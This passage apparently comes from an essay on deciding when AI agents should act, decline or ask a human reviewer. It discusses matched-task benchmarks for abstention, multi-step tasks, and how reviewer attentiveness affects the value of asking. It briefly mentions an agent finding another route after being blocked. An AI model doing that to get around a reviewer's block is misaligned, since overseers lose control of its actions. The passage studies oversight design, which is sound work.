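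A better test would measure both on matched cases. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does this for agents, using pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline in the other. An agent gets credit for declining only if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification, not if it silently stops halfway. Researchers could show reviewers similar pairs of approval requests, such as one where archive_records copies the orders and one where it deletes them.

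The formulas also treat each call separately. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), no existing framework for declining to act addresses tasks with many dependent actions. In these tasks, one refusal can change the value of every later step, and if an agent finds another route after a block, the system checks again with a new $p$.

Better data on reviewers would probably help more than a better estimate of $p$. With the careful reviewer and $H$ = 10,000, a team that estimates $p$ at 0.12% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and asking would still be the best choice. With the inattentive reviewer, an error by a factor of two would be enough to make asking the wrong choice.
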